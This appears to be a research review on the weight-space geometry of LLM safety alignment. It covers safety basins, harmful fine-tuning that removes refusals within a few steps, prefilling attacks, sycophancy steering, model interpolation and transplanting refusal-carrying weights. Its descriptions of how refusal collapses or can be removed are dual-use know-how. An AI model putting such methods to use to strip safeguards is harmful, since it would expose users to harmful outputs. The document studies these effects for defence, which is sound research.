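| Method | Harmful replies on AdvBench | VISAGE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning alone | 24.7% | 21.1 |
| Vaccine | 19.3% | 28.8 |
| SaLoRA | 3.4% | 32.1 |
| Curvature-aware restoration | 1.5% | 56.1 |

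The basin test separates SaLoRA from the new method much more clearly than the ordinary safety test. Two models can refuse almost equally often and still differ in how much noise they tolerate. But the paper's robustness tests used only random noise and prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first few words of the reply. They didn't include further fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the higher VISAGE score would protect the repaired model from it.

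Bach and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's safety mechanisms largely intact. For Qwen2.5-7B, the losses on individual harmful examples before and after fine-tuning correlated at 0.994, compared with 0.014 for examples from Dolly. The high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because correlation is unaffected by a change that shifts all the losses equally. If fine-tuning made every harmful text more probable by the same factor, the correlation would still be 1.

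### Random noise and training

If the effect of random weight noise predicted the effect of training, developers could measure a model's basin once and know how safely customers could fine-tune it. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide some relevant data in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, chosen in different ways, and averaged VISAGE over 100 random directions. An example's gradient here means how strongly training on it would change the original weights.

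| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B: VISAGE | Qwen2.5-7B: ASR | Llama-3.1-8B: VISAGE | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Medium gradient | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Largest gradient | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

Within each model, a lower VISAGE score goes with a higher ASR. But both numbers describe the model after training, so this relationship isn't a prediction. Between the two models, the result is the opposite of what the 2024 study would suggest, since Qwen started with the higher VISAGE score and ended with the higher ASR under every selection method. Bach and colleagues set the range of noise separately for each model, so the starting scores may not be comparable. Using VISAGE to choose between models would require a common scale.

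Distances in weight space raise a more serious doubt. Chen and colleagues estimate that Qwen2.5-7B stays at least 90% safe on average with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.003 on every weight. Over about 7 billion weights, that noise has a total length of 0.003 × √(7 billion) ≈ 251. They compare this with the length of other changes to the same model:

| Change | Distance |
| --- | --- |
| Random noise that safety survives | 251 |
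| From the instruction-tuned model back to its base model | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful AdvBench data | 0.071 |

All of Qwen's instruction and safety training moved its weights only a tenth as far as noise that the tuned model withstands. The base model is therefore well inside the basin's supposed radius, and staying within that radius can't guarantee that a model refuses. Harmful fine-tuning moves the weights even less. After ten steps, the model had learned to begin its replies with "Sure, here is", and its refusals collapsed while its maths, coding and general knowledge remained intact.

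In a high-dimensional weight space, a small change in a harmful direction can do more harm than a much larger random one. Gaussian noise is spread over all 7 billion dimensions, so it typically moves the weights by only 0.003 along any one fixed direction, including that of the harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuning moved them 0.071 along that direction, about 24 times as far, although the noise was about 3,500 times as large overall.

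*AsFT* compared how far a model's weights could move in two directions before safety failed. The alignment direction runs from an unaligned model to its aligned version, and the harmful direction runs towards a harmfully fine-tuned model. The tolerances were 0.129 in the alignment direction and 0.0099 in the harmful direction for Llama-2, 0.659 and 0.0149 for Qwen-2, and 0.307 and 0.0046 for Gemma-2. The models were thus 13 to 67 times as sensitive to movement in the harmful direction.

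*AsFT* concludes that the basin is narrow and that movement perpendicular to the alignment direction is dangerous. The first conclusion fits the measurements better than the second, because almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, and models tolerate the most noise in random directions. Still, when up to a fifth of the training data was harmful, a penalty on perpendicular movement reduced Llama-2's average rate of harmful replies from 21.5% to 4.1% with no loss of accuracy on the training task.

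Training directions also differ from one another. Chen and colleagues rescaled several to the same length as random noise and plotted the model's scores along each. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to an official fine-tuned version resembled a random one, while the direction from training on Alpaca had narrower basins. They also compared training on secure code with training on code that has hidden security flaws, which other researchers had found can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. The insecure-code direction had a much narrower safety basin, but the model kept its general knowledge equally far along both. A developer could run the same test on the direction from a small trial of the intended fine-tuning, which would be more relevant than testing any number of random directions.

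Width in random directions does limit the damage in every direction, but only over tiny distances. Chen and colleagues apply a theorem about functions averaged over Gaussian noise. If a model with noise of standard deviation σ on its weights has an average safety score p, and fine-tuning moves the weights by D, the noisy fine-tuned model scores at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, this guarantee drops below 0.5 once D exceeds 0.0038. The harmful fine-tuning moved the weights more than 18 times as far. The theorem also applies to models with noise added, so it says nothing certain about the exact weights that a developer deploys.

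There is some evidence that widening the basin helps a model retain its earlier training during ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model (127 million parameters) with random noise added to the weights at each step, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca. Its loss on the original kind of text rose from 2.97 to 3.37, compared with 2.94 to 3.49 for a model trained normally. The experiment did not test refusal.

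Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a theory in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* of why even harmless training can move the weights along the sensitive directions. They assume that safety depends mainly on a small set of directions in which the loss curves sharply. A random step produces almost no movement along these directions, and the first steps of training on an unrelated task may not produce any either. But the gradient changes as the weights move, and if the task's curvature couples the gradient to the sensitive directions, the training path bends towards them. Movement along those directions then grows at least in proportion to t², where t is training time. Since the damage grows with the square of that movement, it grows at least in proportion to t⁴.

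At that rate, damage of 0.01 after one unit of training becomes 0.16 after two and 0.81 after three. The curve is smooth, but a developer who checked safety only after the first unit would see almost nothing wrong. The result covers early training and depends on the assumed coupling, which may be weak or absent for a given task. Where it holds, a fine-tuning run that has barely affected refusal can still be leaving the basin.

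## Blending pretrained and instruction-tuned weights

Accuracy, confidence and writing style mostly change gradually as weights move in a straight line from a pretrained model to its instruction-tuned version, unlike refusal, which changes abruptly at the edge of the safety basin. Some behaviours still switch abruptly along the line, and part of the apparent smoothness comes from how researchers measure these changes.

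### Why a straight line can work

Averaging two good networks can give a useless one. Suppose a tiny network has one input, x, and two hidden units. The first computes max(x, 0), the second computes max(−x, 0), and the network outputs the first minus the second, which always equals x. A separate training run might produce the same network with the two units in the opposite order. Both networks are right for every input, but their blend outputs

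(1 − 2λ)²x

This is a quarter of the correct value at λ = 0.25 and zero at the midpoint.

The order of hidden units is just as arbitrary in a large network, and separate training runs usually produce different orders. Two fine-tunes of one pretrained model inherit its order, so a weight in one usually has the same function as the corresponding weight in the other.

In 2018, Garipov and colleagues found that curved paths of low loss (prediction error) connect independently trained image classifiers, even though the loss rises on the straight line between them. Frankle and colleagues introduced the term linear mode connectivity in 2020 for cases where the loss stays low on the straight line too. They trained copies of one network on the same data in different random orders. The copies were linearly connected if they had shared enough early training, and models fine-tuned from one language model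 share all of its pretraining.

In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) blended the weights of Qwen3-4B's Instruct and Thinking versions. The blends they tested worked, although they had expected trouble. The two versions' weights differ by 7.9% of the Instruct weights' length, compared with about 0.6% for two pairs that other researchers had merged successfully.

Yang and colleagues infer that pretrained and instruction-tuned weights are linearly connected from a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. This is weak evidence because it shows only that the endpoints are close, and testing connectivity directly requires evaluating the blends. Two vectors of equal length that differ by 7.9% have a cosine similarity of about 0.997, however the blends between them behave.

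### Linear and spherical blends

Spherical interpolation replaces the straight line with an arc:

θ(λ) = [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₀ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] θ₁

Here Ω is the angle between the two weight vectors. If the vectors have the same length, every point on the arc also has that length, but the points between them on a straight line are shorter. If the vectors are also perpendicular, the midpoint of the line is 29% shorter than the endpoints.

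Linear and spherical interpolation give nearly the same weights when the models are closely related. In the Qwen3-4B pair, the angle between the two versions' weight vectors is about 4.5 degrees if the vectors have equal lengths. At the midpoint, linear interpolation then gives a vector less than 0.1% shorter than spherical interpolation does. This probably explains why the choice between the two methods rarely matters in practice.

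### Accuracy and calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with probability 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where group b contains n_b of the N answers. If a model gives every answer with 90% confidence but gets only 40% right, its ECE is 0.5.

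*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2026) reports that instruction tuning badly damages calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it raised the average confidence of Gemma-3 models from around 40% to over 90%, with little change in accuracy. The researchers then blended the pretrained (λ = 0) and instruction-tuned (λ = 1) weights of Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models at steps of 0.1.

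The table shows spherical blends of Gemma-3-12B. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam, and IFEval tests whether replies follow checkable instructions, such as a minimum length.

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% |
| 0.2 | 43.9% | 0.125 | 26.6% |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 40.7% |
| 0.6 | 43.8% | 0.311 | 48.2% |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.395 | 67.1% |
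| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% |
| 1 | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% |

At λ = 0.4, the blend beats both parents on the exam and has less than half the instruct model's calibration error. But it follows instructions only about half as well, so few developers would want it as a chat model. The 27-billion-parameter model offers a better compromise. At λ = 0.8, it scores 50.6% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 49.4% and 47.8% for its parents. Its ECE is lower than the instruct model's (0.312 versus 0.478), as is its IFEval score (75.6% versus 80.6%).

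Blending the weights along a straight line gave almost the same results as blending along an arc. At λ = 0.5, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 44.04% on MMLU-Pro with the line and 44.07% with the arc. Going past the instruct model (λ > 1) didn't help. The same model's IFEval score fell to 75.4% at λ = 1.1, 58.8% at 1.5 and about 10% at 2.

Hu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning moves a model into a sharp minimum of the loss, and that blending moves it back towards a flatter region where models are better calibrated. They offer this as an interpretation and did not measure the sharpness.

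### A jump at the last step

Some curves in the study jump near the instruct model. On ToxiGen, a test involving hateful text where a higher score is safer, Gemma-3-12B stayed near 43 up to λ = 0.5 and reached 58 at λ = 0.9, while the instruct model scored 86. Qwen2.5-7B stayed between 57.8 and 60.3 from the pretrained model to λ = 0.9, but its instruct model scored 82.8.

Llama-3.1-8B has a similar jump on other measures between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Its IFEval score rose from 39.2% to 73.0%, and its ECE on GPQA rose from 0.080 to 0.320. If the weights alone explain these changes, a blend that is 90% instruct model can lose most of what instruction tuning added.

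I'm wary of that conclusion because many of the jumps fall between the last blend and the official instruct model. Any difference in how the two were run could cause those jumps. For example, the official model might receive prompts in its chat format while the blends received plain text. Testing λ from 0.9 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with identical prompts, would show whether the jumps come from the weights or from how the models were run.

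Hu and colleagues argue that any blend is at least as safe as the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. Their results don't quite support this, though the differences are small. All the Qwen2.5-7B blends score slightly below the pretrained model on ToxiGen. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, Gemma-3-12B scores 56.2 before tuning and 56.4 after it, but its blends score up to 58.8.

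### Writing style across a region of blends

With more than two fine-tuned models, researchers can explore a whole region of weights. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, did this for five attributes of style: simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humour. For each attribute, they used LoRA to fine-tune one Llama-2-7B model towards each extreme. For simplicity, they trained one model on simple children's stories and the other on chapters of novels.

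They blended each pair and then took a weighted average of the results:

θ = θ_pre + Σ_i w_i [(1 − λ_i)Δ_i⁻ + λ_iΔ_i⁺]

Δ_i⁻ and Δ_i⁺ are the changes to the model's parameters from fine-tuning towards the two extremes of attribute i. The coefficient λ_i sets the level of the attribute, and the weights w_i, which sum to 1, set each attribute's share of the blend. With five attributes weighted equally, each pair contributes a fifth of its usual change, so controlling more attributes at once weakens the control over each.

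Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis scored each blend by generating three continuations for each of 1,000 story prompts and having a trained classifier estimate the probability that each text was formal, polite and so on. With a single attribute, the average score rose smoothly with λ. The rise was close to linear for politeness, formality and simplicity, while sentiment and humour levelled off near one or both ends. No blend had higher perplexity on ordinary text than the worse endpoint. The trends continued beyond the endpoints until λ was around −1 or 2, after which the text deteriorated and the scores became erratic.

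When models were combined, changing one λ_i usually had little effect on the other attributes. But when the humorous, formal and simple models were mixed, humour and formality were weakest in the middle, because models trained for one attribute sometimes scored high on another. A developer who wants a moderately formal and humorous model may therefore not get one by choosing the midpoint.

### Adding a weight difference

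*Editing models with task arithmetic* popularised the use of task vectors, which it defines as a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. Researchers can add these vectors to a model's weights to combine skills, or subtract one to weaken a skill.

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, adapt the idea to traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They instruct a model to show the trait, record its replies to simple questions, and fine-tune a copy on those replies without the instruction. They train a second copy on replies that show the opposite trait. The steered model is

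θ + k(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

where θ⁺ and θ⁻ are the two copies' weights and k is the strength. The subtraction removes changes that both copies share, such as learning the format of the training questions.

Activation steering, using directions computed from the same kind of data as the weight changes, was surprisingly weak on sycophancy tests unlike the training questions. Changing the weights worked better, especially at changing the model's answers and not just its tone. In tests that steered the model towards unethical behaviour, activation steering produced reasoning that disagreed with the final answer more often than changing the weights did.

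In their refusal experiment, they first trained a model on GSM8K's grade-school maths problems, with no refusals in the training data. They then tried to make it refuse harmful questions written in the style of those problems, using only examples of blatantly harmful requests. Weight steering worked, while activation steering built from the same refusal data did not. Mixing refusals into the maths training also generalised surprisingly well, so a developer who can still change the training data may not need weight steering.

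Fierro and Roger studied only one approach to activation steering and tested for side effects mainly with multiple-choice questions. A reader of their post informally replicated their method on a 0.6-billion-parameter model and found that the effect grew steadily with strength and the text stayed coherent over a wide range. On the reader's own benchmark, however, eight activation-steering methods did better.

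The experiment also suggests an alternative to the simplest way of repairing a model whose refusals have weakened in fine-tuning, which is to blend the original safe model back in. If θ_s is the safe model and δ is the change from fine-tuning, giving the safe model a weight of λ produces

θ_s + (1 − λ)δ

Interpolating a fine-tuned model back toward its starting weights θ_s shrinks the whole fine-tuning change δ, useful or harmful, by the same factor. This helps only if refusal returns before the new skill disappears. Adding a refusal direction instead keeps δ intact and gives θ_s + δ + k(θ⁺ − θ⁻), so the repair need not undo the new skill. It can still interfere with that skill if the two changes affect the same computations.

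### From brief answers to long reasoning

Interpolating between an instruct model and a reasoning model produces both smooth and abrupt changes in behaviour. In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested blends of the Instruct (λ = 0) and Thinking (λ = 1) versions of Qwen3-4B. The Thinking model writes out its reasoning, then a closing marker, then its answer. For AIME 2025, a hard maths competition, the table gives accuracy, reply length and the share of replies that contain the marker. It also gives accuracy on IFEval.

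| λ | AIME accuracy | Tokens per reply | Replies with marker | IFEval accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 46.6% | 15,097 | 0% | 83.5% |
| 0.2 | 52.2% | 16,794 | 0% | 79.7% |
| 0.4 | 55.8% | 12,448 | 1.4% | 70.2% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 11,189 | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| 0.6 | 71.0% | 12,681 | 100% | 85.9% |
| 0.8 | 80.5% | 17,574 | 99.9% | 86.9% |
| 1 | 80.4% | 22,813 | 99.9% | 86.6% |

Wu and colleagues divide the path into three stages. Below 0.4, the model almost never writes the marker. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the marker appears and accuracy climbs. Above 0.6, replies grow longer, with little gain in accuracy after 0.8. The blend at 0.8 matches the Thinking model's accuracy with 23% fewer tokens.

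The sharp middle stage partly reflects a change in one token. Wu and colleagues print a reply from the blend at λ = 0.4 to a question that asks only for a choice between three phrases. The model deliberates at length, as the Thinking model does, but ends with the wrong marker, so their count records the reply as having no explicit reasoning. If this happens often, it would help explain why accuracy fell while the average IFEval reply grew from 1,174 tokens at λ = 0 to 6,492 at λ = 0.4, since a grader would treat the deliberation as part of the answer.

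They also blended only parts of the network at λ = 0.8, keeping the rest from the Instruct model. Without the Thinking model's feed-forward blocks, the marker appeared in 0.7% of replies. Without its attention blocks, the marker remained in 99.9%, but AIME accuracy fell from 80.5% to 71.5%.

Yang and colleagues describe the same kind of path as smooth and predictable. They report that accuracy and cost rise steadily with λ, and that the main direction of variation in the model's activations correlates with λ at 0.974. Yet in their Qwen3-4B results, the average share of replies with the marker rises from 0% at λ = 0.3 to 64% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. These findings are compatible because an activation can change steadily while the most likely token changes abruptly.

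The position of the switch also depends on the questions. Yang and colleagues blended an older pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. At λ = 0.5, the marker appeared in 71% of replies to grade-school problems, 13% to a harder set and none to AIME problems.

Lan and colleagues found a similar order for accuracy when they tested λ from 0.60 to 0.70 in steps of 0.01, with 20 repetitions. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 pair, most of the gain came between 0.60 and 0.63 on AIME 2024 and between 0.61 and 0.65 on AIME 2025. On HMMT 2025, a harder competition, the gain began only around 0.69. They suggest that blends resemble checkpoints from a training run that gradually turns the Instruct model into the Thinking model. They didn't compare the blends with real checkpoints and note that the developers trained the Thinking model differently.

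*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the marker from the reasoning style. In the smallest pair of models, with 1.5 billion parameters, lowering the reasoning model's share from 1 to 0.8 halved the length of the solutions and cut expressions of hesitation by more than two-thirds, but 96% of the solutions kept the marker. The marker disappeared between 0.8 and 0.6. Measuring only the marker would therefore miss the earlier change in style.

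### Why these curves look smoother than the safety basin

The shape of the change depends partly on the score used to measure it. In the Qwen3-4B blends, AIME accuracy rose by 15 percentage points between λ = 0.4 and 0.6, while the share of replies with the marker rose by almost 99 points. Both scores come from the same replies, so the weights alone can't explain why the curves differ in shape. Results under random noise also support this explanation, because likelihoods changed smoothly while right-or-wrong scores were basin-shaped.

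Averaging over prompts also smooths a curve if the prompts flip at different values of λ. In Yang and colleagues' older pair, an average of 18% of replies contain the marker at λ = 0.5, but the share is 71% on the easiest set and 0% on the two hardest. Testing individual prompts would show how much of the remaining slope comes from averaging.

The direction of a weight change matters too, and Lan and colleagues came close to testing this. They took the difference between the two Qwen3 versions, set a random half of its entries to zero and doubled the others. Each entry Δ became 0 or 2Δ, which is Δ plus or minus Δ. Adding the result to one model therefore gives the other model plus a perturbation with random signs, whose length equals the distance between the two models. This nearly destroyed the model's ability to use language, although blends along the line between the models worked. Lan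 and colleagues meant to test whether a few weights carry the difference, not to explain smooth curves. Wu and colleagues got a working blend of the 4-billion-parameter pair from a method that also drops entries at random, so the damage probably depends on how many entries a method drops and how strongly it applies the rest.

The scale of the horizontal axis may matter as much as any of these. For Qwen2.5-7B, the distance between the pretrained and instruct weights is about a tenth of the size of the random noise that the model withstands. Over that distance, Hu and colleagues' IFEval score rises from 29% to 71%. Per unit of distance, this rise is nearly four times as steep as the collapse of the model's coding score under random noise. The comparison is rough because the two scores measure different abilities, but a curve that looks gentle when λ runs from 0 to 1 can be steeper than the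 basin's edge when both are plotted on the same distance scale.

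## Finding where a change happens

Many of the blending experiments tested λ in steps of 0.1, so a jump between 0.9 and 1 could lie anywhere in the last tenth of the path. Bisection finds its position with few tests. The position doesn't identify the cause, so researchers look for that in other ways, such as moving parts of one model into another.

### Bisection

Bisection starts with two configurations on opposite sides of a threshold and repeatedly tests the midpoint between them. For example, models A and B refuse the household question with probabilities 0.001 and 0.9, and their geometric blend at λ = 0.5 refuses with probability 0.09. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the refusal probability must cross the threshold at least once between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and the search continues in that half.

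| Test | λ | Refusal probability | Remaining interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.74 | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.8125 | 0.62 | 0.75 to 0.8125 |
| 5 | 0.78125 | 0.55 | 0.75 to 0.78125 |

Ten halvings narrow the search to 1/1,024 of the path, here the interval from 0.7578 to 0.7588. An evenly spaced grid with the same resolution would need 1,023 tests between the endpoints.

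*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) uses bisection along a direction in weight space to find the step size at which an update starts to raise the loss instead of lowering it. The search needs only five or six passes through the network. Each comparison is reliable because a loss is a precise number, unlike a refusal rate estimated from sampled replies.

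### How many samples a crossing takes

If a model refuses with probability p, the refusal rate in n independent replies has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of the estimated proportion is largest at p = 0.5, the value the search converges on. Estimating p to within ±0.05 at 95% confidence takes 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384 replies. With 80 prompts, the number in the safety-basin study, the standard error is about 0.056, so the 95% interval is about ±0.11.

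In the search above, the second test has a true refusal probability of 0.48. A sample of 80 replies would put it above 0.5 about 32% of the time, and a sample of 384 about 20% of the time. When that happens, bisection discards the half that contains the crossing and never returns to it. If the later tests were right, the search would end just below 0.75, only 0.01 from the true crossing, but the reported interval, a thousandth of the path wide, would not contain the crossing.

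The error in the crossing's position is the error in the score divided by the slope of the curve. A score error of 0.05 moves the crossing by about 0.02 on the geometric path and 0.06 on the flatter arithmetic one. Locating the arithmetic crossing to within half a thousandth of the path would take about 5 million replies. Steep changes take far fewer replies to locate, because the same score error moves the crossing by only 0.0002 if the slope is 250.

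Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, study a search that needs fewer samples. It starts with equal weight on every interval of the path, then repeatedly takes one sample at the median of the weights and shifts weight towards the side that the result makes more likely. A misleading result therefore reduces the weight on the correct side without eliminating it. With a billion positions, bisection with repeated tests used 2.3 times as many samples as this method. Gretta and Price also prove a lower bound on the number of samples. For 1,024 positions, a threshold of 0.5, a tolerance of 0.05 and a 95% success rate, any method needs at least about 1,200 samples on average in the hardest case. These results assume that the probability never falls along the path.

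The replies also have to be independent. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* classified each prompt from 25 outputs, five from each of five reasoning texts. Outputs from the same reasoning text nearly always have the same outcome, so the 25 carry little more information than five independent ones. The study kept only prompts with at least 80% agreement, which removes those nearest a crossing.

Larsen recommends between one and ten samples per request, depending on the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply agreed with the label from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. Agreement is this high because the model refuses most of Larsen's requests nearly every time, so these figures don't apply near a crossing.

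Greedy decoding removes sampling noise, so with a fixed set of 80 prompts the curve is exact for those prompts. The standard error then describes how much the result might differ on other prompts of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) argues that researchers should plan and analyse evaluations like experiments in other sciences. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) adds that the usual interval is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred test items. For example, if none of 80 attacks succeeds, the usual formula gives an ASR of 0% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval, which Larsen uses for flip rates, runs from 0% to 4.6%.

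### More than one crossing

Suppose the refusal probability crosses 0.5 at λ = 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. At λ = 0.5 it is above 0.5, so bisection keeps the left half and ends at 0.2, missing the other two crossings. Bisection can't start if the probabilities at both endpoints are on the same side of 0.5, as with the inverted U under strong steering.

A coarse grid helps with both problems. The researcher tests, say, eleven evenly spaced points and then bisects between every neighbouring pair whose results fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

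In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a version of this to adjust the strength of an activation patch until it changes the output as much as a reference patch does. They test nine strengths from 0 to 2. If none matches, they take the neighbouring pair closest to 1 that brackets the target and halve the gap up to 12 times. They don't assume that the effect rises steadily with strength, and they record failed searches as failures. They ignore any other brackets because they need only one suitable strength, but someone mapping a path would have to refine them all.

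A grid can still miss two crossings that fall between neighbouring points. A bound on the slope can rule this out. If the score is 0.3 at two points 0.1 apart and never changes faster than 2 per unit of λ, it can't rise above 0.4 between them. Without such a bound, the only way to check is to use a finer grid.

### Two nearly identical configurations

Bisection ends with two configurations that are almost the same, perhaps a thousandth of the path apart, but behave differently. Comparing them involves fewer irrelevant differences than comparing two ordinary prompts, one refused and one answered, which may differ in length, topic and tone. Researchers can run both configurations and track where the small initial difference grows, layer by layer or token by token.

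On a straight line, though, the pair doesn't narrow down which component matters. The difference between two points is

x(λ₂) − x(λ₁) = (λ₂ − λ₁)(x₁ − x₀)

The difference between the two blends has the same direction as the difference between models A and B. If A and B differ in every layer, so do the blends, in the same proportions. Bisection shrinks these differences but doesn't reduce their number.

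Delta debugging, a technique from software testing, narrows down the differences between a case that works and one that fails. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes the algorithm. It splits the differences into groups and tests each group alone, then tests all the differences except each group in turn. It keeps any smaller set that still produces the failure, and splits more finely if there is none. Applied to two requests that differ in eight words, it could find a single word that changes an answer into a refusal, though another word might have the same effect. Every prompt tested along the way would be real text.

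Suitable pairs of prompts are uncommon. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B on 124 pairs, each with a risky request and a closely matched harmless one. The model answered both requests in 59 pairs and refused both in 43. It refused the risky request and answered the harmless one in only 22.

Matched pairs of prompts can reveal similarities that are otherwise hidden. Son and colleagues found that the activations for knowledge refusals and safety refusals were less similar to each other than the activations for their answerable counterparts were. But when they subtracted each counterpart's activations from those of the refused prompt, the two resulting refusal directions were strongly similar.

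Researchers can also test whether an internal difference between two inputs affects behaviour. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) studied 13 cases, selected because the model refused a statement but not a longer version that ended by endorsing the same statement. Restoring the internal difference between the two versions brought refusal back in 12 of the 13 cases (95% Wilson interval: 67% to 99%).

### Where a change appears and what causes it

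In the three-token example, the greedy reply changes from an answer to a request for clarification at λ = 1/3. The answer's logit starts 2 above the clarification request's, and this gap shrinks at a constant rate. The last 0.001 of λ before the change removes only 0.006 of the gap, about 0.3% of the total. That stretch contributes no more to the change than any earlier stretch of the same length.

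*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes networks that learn modular addition, whose accuracy on new problems can jump long after training begins. Measurements inside such networks have shown the relevant structure forming gradually before the jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that internal and behavioural changes need not happen together or be equally abrupt.

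A crossing can also move when only the test changes, for example when it requires longer answers to be entirely correct. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives a formula for this shift in terms of model scale N. If the error on each part of an answer falls as N^(−α), requiring k parts to be right multiplies the scale needed by about k^(1/α).

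The same caution applies to depth. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times. After one loop, a simple classifier could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones almost as well as after the last loop, but the direction that the final stage uses for refusal had not yet settled. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of grammar, found that in two instruction-tuned models, patching worked best ten layers after the layer where the information was easiest to read. In two base models, these layers were close together.

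Restoring a behaviour at some location also doesn't show that protecting that location would preserve that behaviour. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that clean activations restored refusal at a reproducible depth, but protecting the layers up to that depth didn't reliably preserve refusal during harmful fine-tuning.

### Moving parts of an aligned model into an unaligned one

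Researchers use component transplants to find which part of a model is responsible for a behaviour. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) moved activations from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B into its base model, one layer at a time. On 80 pairs of replies, this made the base model favour the reply that people preferred, with the largest effect in the middle layers. A regression singled out layer 8, but its coefficient was negative, so a larger difference between the models at that layer was associated with a smaller gain. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that layer 8 drives the improvement.

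*Localizing Safety Alignment*, from August 2026, copies weights from a safety-trained model into the model that serves as its unaligned base. The weights go from RealSafe-R1-7B into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and from saferlhf_ultra_sft into Llama-3.1-8B.

They used four benchmarks. TwinPrompt and SGXSTest pair harmful requests with similar harmless ones, AdvBench contains only harmful requests, and OR-Bench contains harmless requests that models tend to refuse. From each harmful set they kept up to 30 requests that the aligned model refused and the base model answered. The table shows how many of the 30 each hybrid refused after receiving either all the attention weights or all the MLP weights. (MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, is another name for the feed-forward blocks.)

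| Base model and transplanted weights | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Qwen, attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen, MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| Llama, attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, MLP | 21 | 4 | 17 |

The MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every comparison. With 100 new prompts for the DeepSeek-Qwen pair, the MLP weights restored 61 refusals and the attention weights restored 8. But the MLP blocks hold about seven times as many weights as the attention blocks in that model, and about four times as many in Llama. The experiment therefore shows that more of the transferable refusal is in the MLP blocks, but it doesn't show that each MLP weight matters more. The hybrid with RealSafe's MLP weights also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention hybrid.

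The researchers then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added them greedily, choosing at each step the block that produced the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. These are the TwinPrompt results, again out of 30:

| Blocks added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Qwen | 7 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 24 | 19 | – |
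| Llama | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 21 |

In five of the six searches, adding an aligned block reduced refusal at some point. On the 100 new prompts, refusals fell from 64 with six blocks to 61 with all seven.

Some of these falls may be noise, since the models sampled their replies at a temperature of 0.6. The OR-Bench results happen to include three measurements of the same DeepSeek-Qwen hybrid, because the order in which the seven blocks are put in no longer matters once all of them are in place. The paper reports 3, 3 and 6 refusals out of 30 for this hybrid. Greedy selection also adds a bias, because picking the best of several noisy results tends to pick a lucky one. The last step offers no choice and so lacks this bias, which can make the result appear to fall there.

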